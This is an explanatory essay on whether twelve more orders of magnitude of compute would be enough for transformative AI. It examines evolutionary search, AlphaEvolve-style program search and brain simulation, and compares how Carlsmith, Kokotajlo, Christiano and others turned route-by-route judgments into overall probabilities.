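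Without the Self-Indication Assumption, we need other evidence to estimate how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning and tool use, although our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. The selection effect does not explain this, because observers need intelligence to evolve only in their own line. These cases therefore suggest that evolving clever animals from simple nervous systems was not extremely hard. However, nervous systems may have needed great luck to evolve, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that could never develop into something like ours.

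One reader of the argument also objected that, in fossil data, brain size relative to body size seems to stagnate throughout the age of the dinosaurs and to rise only after the extinction that ended it. If intelligence on land depended on that extinction, crows and elephants are weaker evidence, because their intelligence resulted from the same lucky event as ours.

The timing of evolution also limits how many improbable steps there can have been. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than the whole time T for which a planet is habitable. Among the planets that succeed, the share that finish by time t is:

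(t/T)^n

Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which had perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. If this required seven hard steps, it would have evolved this early on only about 21% of the planets where it evolves at all, and more steps would make that share smaller. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

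These arguments count against extreme luck, but much smaller amounts of luck could still determine whether a fixed budget is enough. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a thousand, the required reduction in compute rises from a factor of a million to a factor of a billion, and none of the evidence excludes this. The head start helps here too, because designers who copy a known nervous system do not have to wait for one to evolve, but only if they understand it well enough to copy whatever made it capable of further improvement.

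### Skunkworks

Engineers already test designs in simulation, and in a few cases a program has also produced the design. NASA's three Space Technology 5 satellites, launched on 22 March 2006, carried antennas designed by evolutionary algorithms. The engineers chose the basic form, a single bent wire, and the program varied the bends and simulated each candidate's performance. The NASA team reported that a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* adds that the mission requirements changed while the first antennas were being tested, and that the algorithms needed only minimal changes to meet the new requirements.

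Skunkworks would do this throughout engineering. Kokotajlo divides the extra twelve OOMs into two halves:

10^12 = 10^6 for more detailed simulation × 10^3 variants × 10^3 generations

Any company that could afford one ordinary simulation in reality could therefore afford the whole search in the hypothetical. He suggests that a copy of OmegaStar could make the search more intelligent.

In a simulation of flowing air, doubling the resolution halves the grid spacing in all three dimensions and the time step, which takes 16 times the compute. A millionfold increase in compute therefore makes the grid only about 32 times finer. This does not make the simulation a million times more accurate, but it could be enough to capture turbulence that a coarse model has to approximate.

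The value of testing a million designs depends on how the parts of a design interact. A design with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n versions, so a million tests cover every version of a design with 20 choices. Even if all twelve OOMs went to testing, they would add only 40 choices to what engineers could already search exhaustively. If instead each choice helps or hurts regardless of the rest, a program can test the choices one at a time, and a million tests settle a million choices. Evolutionary search works well on problems close to this second kind, where many small changes each bring a small gain. The antenna was also easy because people had already reduced the problem to the shape of one wire.

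### What a simulator does not know

The physics of antennas has been known since the nineteenth century, so a simulator can predict an antenna's behaviour from the shape of the wire. A drug's effect depends on facts about the body that nobody has measured, and extra compute cannot supply them. Kokotajlo cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a sign that Skunkworks might design nanomachines. But AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. In fields that lack such data, researchers have to run experiments to collect it.

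Searching also makes simulator errors more harmful. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve, the luckiest of a million designs gets a score almost five standard deviations too high. When the designs differ less than that in real quality, the search will mostly select designs whose scores are too high. Real tests of the best candidates would reveal these errors, but they take time, and the hypothetical allows only five years.

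Even if all of this goes well, it is doubtful that better engineering would count as transformative AI, and Kokotajlo was not sure that Skunkworks would be a big deal. He mainly suggested that it could make weapons of mass destruction much easier for small states and other groups to build. That could count as transformative AI, though not as APS-AI.

The fastest computers of the early 1950s performed a few thousand operations per second, and by 2012 Japan's K computer performed 10^16. Engineers used this gain of about twelve OOMs to design aircraft, chips and much else, but world economic growth did not accelerate. The comparison with Skunkworks is imperfect because the gain came over 60 years and people still did most of the designing. Kokotajlo later conceded that Skunkworks holds up poorly against the objection that people could have made the same argument in earlier eras. He thought it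 added only a little to the total probability.

### Language models that propose the variants

The best recent results come from searches in which a language model writes the variants. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, starts with a problem description, a simple program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones go into the next round. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the language model as a "mutation operator" with knowledge of the subject. The model's proposals are often wrong, but the evaluator discards those that fail.

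AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians tried the system on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most and improved on several. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied a similar method to the question of how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a block made only of ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to practical code for computing on encrypted data.

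A simple formula shows why the language model helps. Let g be the compute needed to generate a variant, e the compute needed to evaluate it, and p the chance that it is an improvement. The expected cost of one improvement is:

(g + e) / p

A random change to a program takes almost no compute to generate but very rarely helps. Suppose a language model uses as much compute to write a variant as the evaluator uses to test it, and raises the chance of an improvement from one in a million to one in a hundred. Each attempt then takes twice as much compute, but each improvement takes 5,000 times less. The saving is even larger when testing a variant takes much more compute than writing it, as it would with Skunkworks' millionfold finer simulations. Using a language model is also the most promising answer to exponential search spaces, because a model competent in the subject never tries most of the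 hopeless combinations.

People still have to define what counts as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) notes that many scientific problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to evaluate. Its system, DeepEvolve, adds a research stage before coding and a separate agent to fix errors. These additions extend the method to larger programs, but it still needs a score that a computer can calculate.

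The contribution of the evolutionary part is less clear. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler ways of using a language model can compete with these systems. If this holds generally, the results come mostly from the model and the evaluator, and the elaborate selection process matters less. But *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports strong results for the cost from open-weight models, so a good search may partly make up for a weaker model.

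Search, as AI companies and mathematicians now practise it, is hardly a separate route. It depends on a model that has learned from human text and code, and it resembles the selection among programs in Amp(GPT-7). A project could have built the search loop itself in 2020, but it would first have had to train a model good enough to propose useful changes. If scaling up language models failed to produce such a model, this kind of search would fail too.

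Crystal Nights in its original form, by contrast, could succeed even if large neural networks trained in the usual way can't lead to transformative AI. The results from AlphaEvolve and its successors are not evidence that it would, because those systems all started with a model that already contained a great deal of human knowledge, whereas Crystal Nights has to produce intelligence from creatures that have none.

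## Simulating a brain

Neuromorph, the last of Kokotajlo's five programmes, starts by copying a human brain, whereas Crystal Nights has to evolve an intelligent brain from almost nothing. Neuromorph scans a person's brain, builds a simulated network that matches the scan as closely as possible, and fills in whatever the scan missed with random but biologically plausible details. It then runs the network for a simulated year to see whether it learns anything. The first attempts would probably produce gibberish, so the project changes the filled-in details and tries again, billions of times.

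Simulating a brain is an easier goal than whole brain emulation, the reproduction of a particular brain in a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that gets the outputs right in another way is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

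In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo assumes that the scanners of 2020 were not good enough for emulating a particular person, and that his neuron model might be too crude anyway. Neuromorph only has to produce something intelligent, which need not have the scanned person's memories or personality.

### The cost of ten billion brain-years

Kokotajlo uses the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 for how ions flowing through a neuron's membrane produce an electrical spike. He takes its cost, 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which gives:

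1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s × 8.6 × 10^10 ≈ 10^17 FLOP/s

One simulated year then takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the training compute of GPT-3. Kokotajlo rounds this up to 10^25. The search runs 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, each for a year:

10^5 × 10^5 × 10^25 = 10^35 FLOP

Without the rounding, the total is 3.3 × 10^34 FLOP, a third of the budget. The rest may be needed, because Kokotajlo wants to search with stochastic gradient descent, and training a network this way takes about three times as much compute as running it. That brings the total back to 10^35 FLOP. It is doubtful that the method would work here, because a simulated year has 30 billion millisecond steps, which could make vanishing gradients a much worse problem than in OmegaStar.

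Almost all of this compute goes to the search. Someone who already had a complete and correct description of a brain could simulate 20 years of its activity with less than 10^26 FLOP.

### How much detail a neuron needs

The figure of 1.2 million FLOP/s comes from modeling a neuron as a single point. But neurons have long branches, and different parts of a branch can behave differently, so more detailed models divide each cell into compartments, and still more detailed ones would include the chemistry inside the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the compute needed to simulate a whole brain at several such levels of detail.

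In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated how much compute would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, whether or not the computer imitated neurons. He used four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from artificial systems that already do the job of some part of the brain, applying physical limits to the brain's energy use, and estimating how much the brain's parts communicate. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is unlikely to be needed.

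The last column of the table gives the number of simulated years that 10^35 FLOP would buy.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per brain | FLOP per simulated year | Brain-years in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to match the brain's performance (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one point per neuron (Kokotajlo) | 10^17 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^10 |
| Spiking network (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^9 |
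| Neurons in compartments (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^22 | 3 × 10^29 | 300,000 |
| Chemistry of metabolism (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^25 | 3 × 10^32 | 300 |
| Single molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^43 | 3 × 10^50 | none |

The full search of ten billion brain-years fits the budget only if simulating a neuron takes less than about 3.7 million FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues recently estimated 0.3 million FLOP/s for a mouse neuron modelled as a single point and 4 million, slightly above the limit, for one with five compartments. With Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for compartments, the budget covers about 560 generations of 560 brains. If the simulation has to include metabolism, the budget covers 300 attempts, which allows almost no search.

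Some writers think even Carlsmith's figure is too high. He estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses in a brain each second. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* narrows that range to 10^13 to 10^14 and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit for human-level AI. One reply was that the brain's activity is sparse and that graphics chips handle sparse operations badly.

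But low estimates like these are of limited use to Neuromorph, because they assume that someone has worked out which features of the brain matter and written efficient software for only those. A project that doesn't know which features matter has to simulate most of them, or use part of its search to find out which ones it can omit.

### The worm test

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of the idea in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. If Neuromorph is likely to work for a human brain, why has nobody done the same for the worm? Simulating a worm's nervous system for one day, for 100 generations of 100 worms, takes very little compute:

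302 × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s × 86,400 s × 100 × 100 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

A single V100 chip could do this in under three hours. Simulating ten billion worms for their usual two-week lifespan would take only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 14 times the training compute of GPT-3.

Kokotajlo replied that small brains are harder to simulate per neuron. This fits his post, where he expects a simulated brain to organise itself by learning, as a child's brain does. A worm learns too, but it has few neurons to spare and much of its behaviour is inborn, so a search has to get more of the details right in advance.

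The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the worm's wiring is less exact than it suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both behave normally. A human brain also has almost 300 million times as many neurons as the worm. The worm could therefore be much harder to simulate per neuron and still be far easier to simulate as a whole, unless learning supplies most of what a large brain needs.

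The test also depends on what counts as success. If the simulated worm has to match a real one, the test is stricter than what Neuromorph requires, because Neuromorph does not have to reproduce a particular person. If the worm only has to crawl towards food, an ordinary artificial network of a few hundred units could probably do this, and success would be weak evidence about human intelligence. The lack of a good worm model is therefore stronger evidence against emulation than against Neuromorph. But it does show that ample compute and a wiring diagram are not enough to reproduce even a very small nervous system.

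### The details nobody has specified

Shah's broader objection was that the plan leaves too much open. It doesn't specify how the neurons should be connected, whether a random network with the right average number of connections is good enough, or how the senses feed into it. He expected that a project which just picked answers would get "gibberish eternally", and that one which searched over all the possible answers would soon run out of compute.

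A rough calculation supports him. If each generation keeps only the best of its 100,000 brains, each selection supplies about 17 bits of information, so 100,000 generations supply at most 1.7 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes, some 3,600 times as much. The real gap is smaller, because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain and the scan would supply part of what is missing. Even so, selection alone could determine only a small fraction of what evolution had to determine.

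Gradient descent would do better, because each run could improve millions of numbers at once. But it can adjust only the numbers that the designers put into the model. If the model leaves out a chemical signal that learning depends on, gradient descent cannot add it.

### Scaling up existing brain models

Starting with a model that neuroscientists have already built leaves fewer details open. Nathan Helm-Burger (2022) argued for this approach in *What more compute does for brain-like models*, in reply to Shah. He proposed simulating half of a human neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most abstract reasoning, and training it for 15 simulated years. He argued that half should be enough because children who lose a whole hemisphere early in life can regain close to normal function.

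Helm-Burger estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for a network of simple spiking neurons, then suggested adding an order of magnitude because the simple neurons may leave out something important. He gave this approach only about a 5% chance of producing human-level AI. With twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute, he gave a 95% chance to the methods of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate rat cortex in great biophysical detail. He thought the project had included every detail it could justify as possibly important, so it had almost certainly included the ones that make a brain intelligent.

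His figures for Blue Brain imply that simulating 13 billion neurons for the 15 years would take 2.4 × 10^34 FLOP, a quarter of the budget, at 3.8 × 10^15 FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. (His formula uses 1.3 billion neurons, apparently a slip, since he puts half the neocortex at 13 billion.) He adds that human neurons have more synapses than a rat's, which could multiply the compute needed by up to almost 100 and put even one run over budget.

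But the figure per neuron is probably far too high. Helm-Burger derived it from running times on a supercomputer, put a question mark beside one of the inputs, and called his estimates a "stupidly wasteful upper bound". Blue Brain models each neuron with about 20,000 equations. If a computer solves them every 0.025 milliseconds, a common step in such models, using ten operations per equation, each neuron takes 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s, almost 500,000 times less than Helm-Burger's figure. The whole run then takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and the budget is enough for two million such runs.

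This version is therefore unlikely to fail for lack of compute, and the 95% depends on whether the model would learn. Shah predicted that it would not produce human-level AI. Kokotajlo was not convinced either, and asked for a list of the ways it could fail, with a probability for each. One possible reason for failure is that the model covers only the neocortex. A child who has lost a hemisphere still has a body that can act on the world and the deeper brain structures that produce hunger, fear and reward, which a simulated half-neocortex would lack unless someone added them.

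Shah also asked why anyone would use such models if ordinary neural networks need less compute. Helm-Burger answered that such models are other options to try if ordinary networks stop improving. He believes the models learn from much less data, so 15 years of experience would be enough, as it is for a person.

### Worms, flies, mice and people

Neuroscientists have made a good deal of progress since 2020, mostly on small animals. Schons (*Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026) and Zanichelli and colleagues describe this progress.

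| Animal | Neurons | Wiring maps | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten animals | 136 neurons, steering a body towards food |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole adult brains | Whole brain, for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

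The best worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), partly answers Shah's question. It simulates 136 neurons in fine compartments, with 14 types of ion channel. The team had electrical recordings to check only five of the neurons and inferred the properties of the rest from those five. They then adjusted the synapses by computer until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The simulated worm crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag. This method is close to Neuromorph's, which starts from a scan and searches for what the scan leaves out, and it worked for one behaviour. But the search was guided by recordings of real activity, which Neuromorph would not have for a human brain.

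Other experiments on worms show why the wiring diagram was not enough. Researchers activated neurons with light and measured the response in 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the diagram, because worm neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the fruit fly brain from the complete wiring of an adult brain. When they sent sugar signals to its taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in real flies, and the model reproduced feeding and grooming. According to Schons, most of the virtual brain was kept silent to keep it from interfering, and the model does not fly, learn or court.

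Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain in 2024, using 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The run shows that computers can already handle the number of neurons, but it is little evidence about whether such a network could think, because nearly all the connections were guesses.

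### Compute or measurement

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the final report from January 2026, names a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to emulating a brain, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Schons notes that a single chip of the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has. Yet nobody has recorded more than about half of a worm's neurons at once, and those recordings last only minutes. The worm bends and twists as it crawls, so software loses track of the cells.

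Hardware does matter for simulating larger brains. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* lists memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammals, ahead of raw processing power. Kokotajlo's Compute Fairy improves both, so they would not delay Neuromorph.

Faster computers would also help with part of the measurement. To map a brain's wiring, researchers cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them, and trace every neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours at the rate of one recent human dataset. The memo predicts that automation will remove this obstacle, leaving physical scanning as the limit. With a trillion times more compute, the tracing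 problem might be solved quickly.

Scanning a human brain would be a major obstacle. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, cited by Schons, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes five years. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume, so scanning one in the five years the hypothetical allows would take 60,000 microscopes. Newer methods that expand the tissue and use ordinary light microscopes should be much faster, but they were not ready in 2020. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, and he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

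A Neuromorph project in the hypothetical would therefore have to start with something like Fudan's MRI scan, which shows the brain's rough layout but almost none of its wiring. Search and learning would have to supply the rest, and search can supply only a small part of it. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether a very large, roughly brain-like network can learn to be intelligent from experience, which is nearly the same question as for artificial networks.

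## How forecasters turned the routes into one probability

Only one route has to work for 10^35 FLOP to be enough, so a forecaster with a probability for each route needs the chance that they don't all fail. If the routes are independent and route i works with probability p_i, that chance is:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Three independent routes with a 30% chance each give 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. This is too high if the routes tend to fail together. The chain rule allows for that. A forecaster takes the routes in order and asks how likely each one is to work if all the earlier ones have failed:

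P(at least one works) = p_1 + (1 − p_1) × q_2 + (1 − p_1) × (1 − q_2) × q_3 + …

Here q_2 is the chance that route 2 works given that route 1 has failed, and q_3 is the chance that route 3 works given that routes 1 and 2 have failed.

Either way, the total is at least as high as the probability of the most promising route. But Cotra's total is a weighted average over rival hypotheses, so it can't exceed the probability under the most favourable one. Someone who combines routes will therefore tend to reach a higher number than someone who averages over hypotheses.

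### Carlsmith's 65%

Carlsmith's estimate for APS-AI follows the chain rule. He gave multimodal scaling a 35% chance, which leaves 65%. If that failed, he thought training on long tasks had a 40% chance of working, which adds 26 points and leaves 39%. He gave everything else a 10% chance if both of those failed, which adds about 4 points:

0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.39 = 0.649

The sum is right, and the more exotic routes add little to it. Without them, his total would still be 61%. The 35% affects the total most, but lowering it by 10 points would lower the total by only 5.4 points, because the later routes would make up part of the loss.

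In an earlier draft, Carlsmith put the probability at 25% for scaling and about 55% in total. Combining that 25% with his later conditional figures gives about 60%, so he had probably become a little more hopeful about the other routes as well.

### Kokotajlo's 90% and 80%

Kokotajlo's first estimate, in March 2021, was 90%. His inside view, meaning his own reasoning about the case before any discount for errors in that reasoning, was 99%. So of the 10% chance of failure in his published estimate, nine percentage points came from the general discount and one came from problems he could foresee with the designs.

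He also polled readers on the question. In April he wrote that the poll made it look as if hardly anyone would answer below 80%, but that he had since talked to at least a few people who did. Readers chose whether to answer, so the poll is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

After those conversations, Kokotajlo listed ways in which 10^35 FLOP might not be enough. He began with a break in the scaling laws, which by his figures had a 16% chance of happening and defeating Amp(GPT-7). He allowed 15% for failure of the scaling routes and, independently, 30% for failure of all the rest:

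1 − 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.955

He called this 95%, then subtracted 10 points in case the horizon-length argument was right after all and 5 points for problems nobody had thought of, which left 80%. His comment names the two scaling routes as Crystal Nights and OmegaStar, but he apparently meant Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar, since Crystal Nights does not depend on the scaling laws. The arithmetic is the same either way.

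Less than 5 points of the 20% chance of failure come from the calculation over routes. Doubling the chance that the scaling routes fail, from 15% to 30%, would lower the overall probability of success by only 4.5 points. The two deductions, which are simply judgments about what could make every route fail at once, account for three-quarters of the failure probability.

Kokotajlo's deduction for horizon length may also be too large on his own assumptions. Long horizons are mainly a problem for trained networks. If they ruled out only the scaling routes, the other routes would still have a 70% chance of succeeding, and he should have deducted about 3 points instead of 10.

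That 70% is a large part of his disagreement with Carlsmith, who gave the corresponding routes 10%. If Carlsmith adopted Kokotajlo's 70%, his total would rise from 65% to 88%. If Kokotajlo adopted Carlsmith's 10%, his total would fall from 80% to a little over 70%.

The evidence on these routes favours the lower figure. Crystal Nights needs a millionfold reduction in compute that nobody has derived, Skunkworks might not be transformative even if it worked, and Neuromorph lacks a usable brain scan. Kokotajlo later told Carlsmith that Skunkworks and Neuromorph add some probability to the total, "but not much", so Crystal Nights must account for nearly all of the 70%.

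### Christiano's 70%

Christiano didn't add up routes at all. When Kokotajlo asked for his estimate in 2021, he put a 90% chance on transformative AI being possible in some sense with twelve more OOMs. If it was possible, he thought there was an 80% chance that people would manage to build it within five years:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Christiano's answer was 70%. The 80% accounts for the problem of adapting algorithms that researchers had tuned to the compute budgets they had. He was unsure how much the algorithms would have to change to use a trillion times more compute. He warned that he hadn't thought about the numbers much and hadn't read Kokotajlo's post in detail.

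Christiano also expected Amp(GPT-7) to fail. This is consistent with his 90% estimate, because someone can be confident that researchers would find a good use for the compute without expecting any particular design to work.

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reasoned similarly about a budget of 10^50 FLOP, which is 10^15 times larger than Kokotajlo's. He imagined training one model, much like OmegaStar, to predict all the data people have ever produced and to play every game ever made. He gave this plan about an 80% chance of producing artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the algorithms of 2023 and 50% with those of 2013, so ten years of better algorithms raised his estimate by about 30 points even at that budget. He put perhaps 90% on the 2023 algorithms being enough by some route, and said he was much less confident in this plan than in the principle that AGI will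 come if the compute is there.

An overall judgment of this kind includes routes that nobody has thought of yet, which adding up a list of routes leaves out. But it is hard to check, because a critic can't work out how many tokens an unnamed "something smarter" needs, as they can for GPT-7.

### Why the totals are not directly comparable

| Forecaster | Target | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
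| Carlsmith | APS-AI | Chain of three groups of routes | 65% |
| Kokotajlo, March 2021 | TAI by the end of 2020 | Overall judgment, discounted from 99% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo, April 2021 | The same | Two independent groups of routes, then two deductions | 80% |
| Christiano | TAI within five years | Chance that it is possible × chance that people adapt in time | 70% |

The most important difference between the three forecasters is what they count as failure, and their order depends on it. Kokotajlo told Christiano that being unable to adapt quickly to "magically increased compute" shouldn't count, and asked whether Christiano's answer was then close to 90%. If the question is whether C ≤ 10^35, Kokotajlo is right, and Christiano is more optimistic than he is. If failure to adapt does count, and Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's 80% chance of adapting, Kokotajlo's total falls to 64%, almost the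 same as Carlsmith's.

The targets also differ in ways beyond the mismatch between TAI and APS-AI. Kokotajlo asked Christiano about any of three outcomes: AGI, TAI or an "AI-induced Point of No Return", after which people can do little to change how AI turns out. He said this was basically the same question as the one in his poll, though not identical. Christiano answered for TAI. The chance of any one of the three outcomes is at least as high as the chance of TAI alone.

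The forecasters also lowered their estimates by different amounts to allow for errors they couldn't identify. Kokotajlo reported that Cotra had told him 80% seemed plausible to her too, but that she was trying to adjust downwards for biases and unknown problems. If so, part of the gap between her 50% and his 80% comes from how far they trusted an argument that seemed convincing, rather than from disagreement about any route.

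The estimates are also not independent. Kokotajlo lowered his after talking to sceptics, and he and Carlsmith read and criticised each other's work. All of the totals are above one half, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters had never spoken to each other.

### Multiplying steps instead of routes

Forecasters can reach a very different kind of number by dividing the problem into steps that must all succeed. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for an essay contest that Open Philanthropy ran. Their target was AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. For each of ten steps, they estimated the probability of success by 2043 given that the earlier steps had succeeded:

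| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Far greater production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
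| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five steps alone give 1.1%, and the five possible derailments reduce that by a little over three-fifths.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that almost any list of ten probabilities will have a small product, and asked whether their framework was a trick. They answered that the steps were general enough to include parallel ways of reaching the goal, and that each probability assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they expected a world close to transformative AGI to build chip factories much faster than today's. As a check, they applied the framework to 2100 and got 41%.

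That check shows that the framework does not force a low answer. If all ten steps had the same probability, that probability would be about 58% for a total of 0.4% and about 91% for a total of 41%. But the check can't show that the figures for 2043 are right.

The main criticism was that the forecast was an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability and gets a tiny product, even for things that then happen. Often the forecaster has overlooked ways around a stage. Another commenter thought it premature to call this a fallacy, because Yudkowsky had based it on only two examples. One was the statistician Nate Silver's breakdown of Donald Trump's chances, which turned out badly wrong. The other was an estimate about cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) that nobody can check yet. The commenter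 added that businesses often estimate in steps how many potential customers will buy, and do fairly well.

Christiano made the criticism more precise by comparing the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its mean. The right answer is one half. Requiring each quantity to be above its own mean gives 1/2^5, or about 3%, because this ignores every case where a high value makes up for a low one. Similarly, in AI, very efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and cheap chips make up for wasteful algorithms.

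Sanders replied that they had avoided this mistake by multiplying conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that conditioning doesn't help, because the error is in treating each condition as necessary. In the example with five independent quantities, the conditional and unconditional probabilities are the same, so the product is still wrong.

Sanders and Christiano had the same disagreement about war. Sanders explained that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay transformative AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace. Christiano objected that war is then just one factor that makes the date later, and that the list should also include factors that make it earlier.

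Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, calculated how much this could matter. He proposed three extreme events that might put the world back on track for transformative AGI by 2043, and gave each a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, which raises the overall estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, the estimate would still rise to a little over 3%. Sanders conceded that they hadn't given such scenarios explicit probability, that doing so was very reasonable, and that it leads to much higher numbers. This is a serious concession because their main conclusion was that the odds are below 1%.

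Even if the 0.4% were right, it would be of little use for estimating the chance of success with a budget of 10^35 FLOP. Assuming the budget removes the questions about chip production, power, war and depressions, as well as the limit of $25 an hour. It also changes the step for algorithms. Christiano guessed that machine learning from 2013 could do more or less anything that the methods of 2023 could, given much more compute and some fiddling. If so, whether the algorithms are good enough depends on how much compute is available. In discussing the paper, Sanders gave 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 operations as an example of what training an early AGI might take. Most of that range is below 10^35 FLOP, so one could accept both the 0.4% and a high probability that Kokotajlo's budget is enough.

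A long list of routes can make the estimate too high, just as a long list of necessary steps can make it too low. Ten necessary steps with an 80% chance each give a total of 11%, while ten independent routes with a 20% chance each give 89%. Both totals depend heavily on the length of the list. A forecaster who splits one route into two without lowering the probability of either will get a higher total, even though the routes themselves haven't changed.

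### Inputs without outcomes

Each p_i in these formulas combines the chance that a system can be trained as described with the chance that it would then be transformative. Kokotajlo gave Christiano an example answer that separates the two, with a 25% chance that the scaling trends stop and a 25% chance that, if they continue, the results don't count as transformative. The combined probability is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which Kokotajlo gave as about 60%.

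Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the sketches describe inputs rather than outcomes, so they barely help a reader estimate the second probability. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to the claim that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would presumably be useful for engineering simulations. Nostalgebraist thought one could replace all five sketches with a single sentence saying that we could greatly scale up five kinds of system, and lose little.

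Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He said his main purpose had been to draw attention to a disagreement. He had read Cotra's report many times and started several documents about points he disputed. The probability at 10^35 FLOP made the most difference to her conclusion, so he dropped the other points and published his argument about that one. He had hoped readers would reply with specific reasons why OmegaStar or another design would fail, and he still wanted someone to write that post. He also thought he could have made much the same case with six extra OOMs, but he chose not to because he wanted to keep some distance between his post and a set of instructions for building AGI soon.

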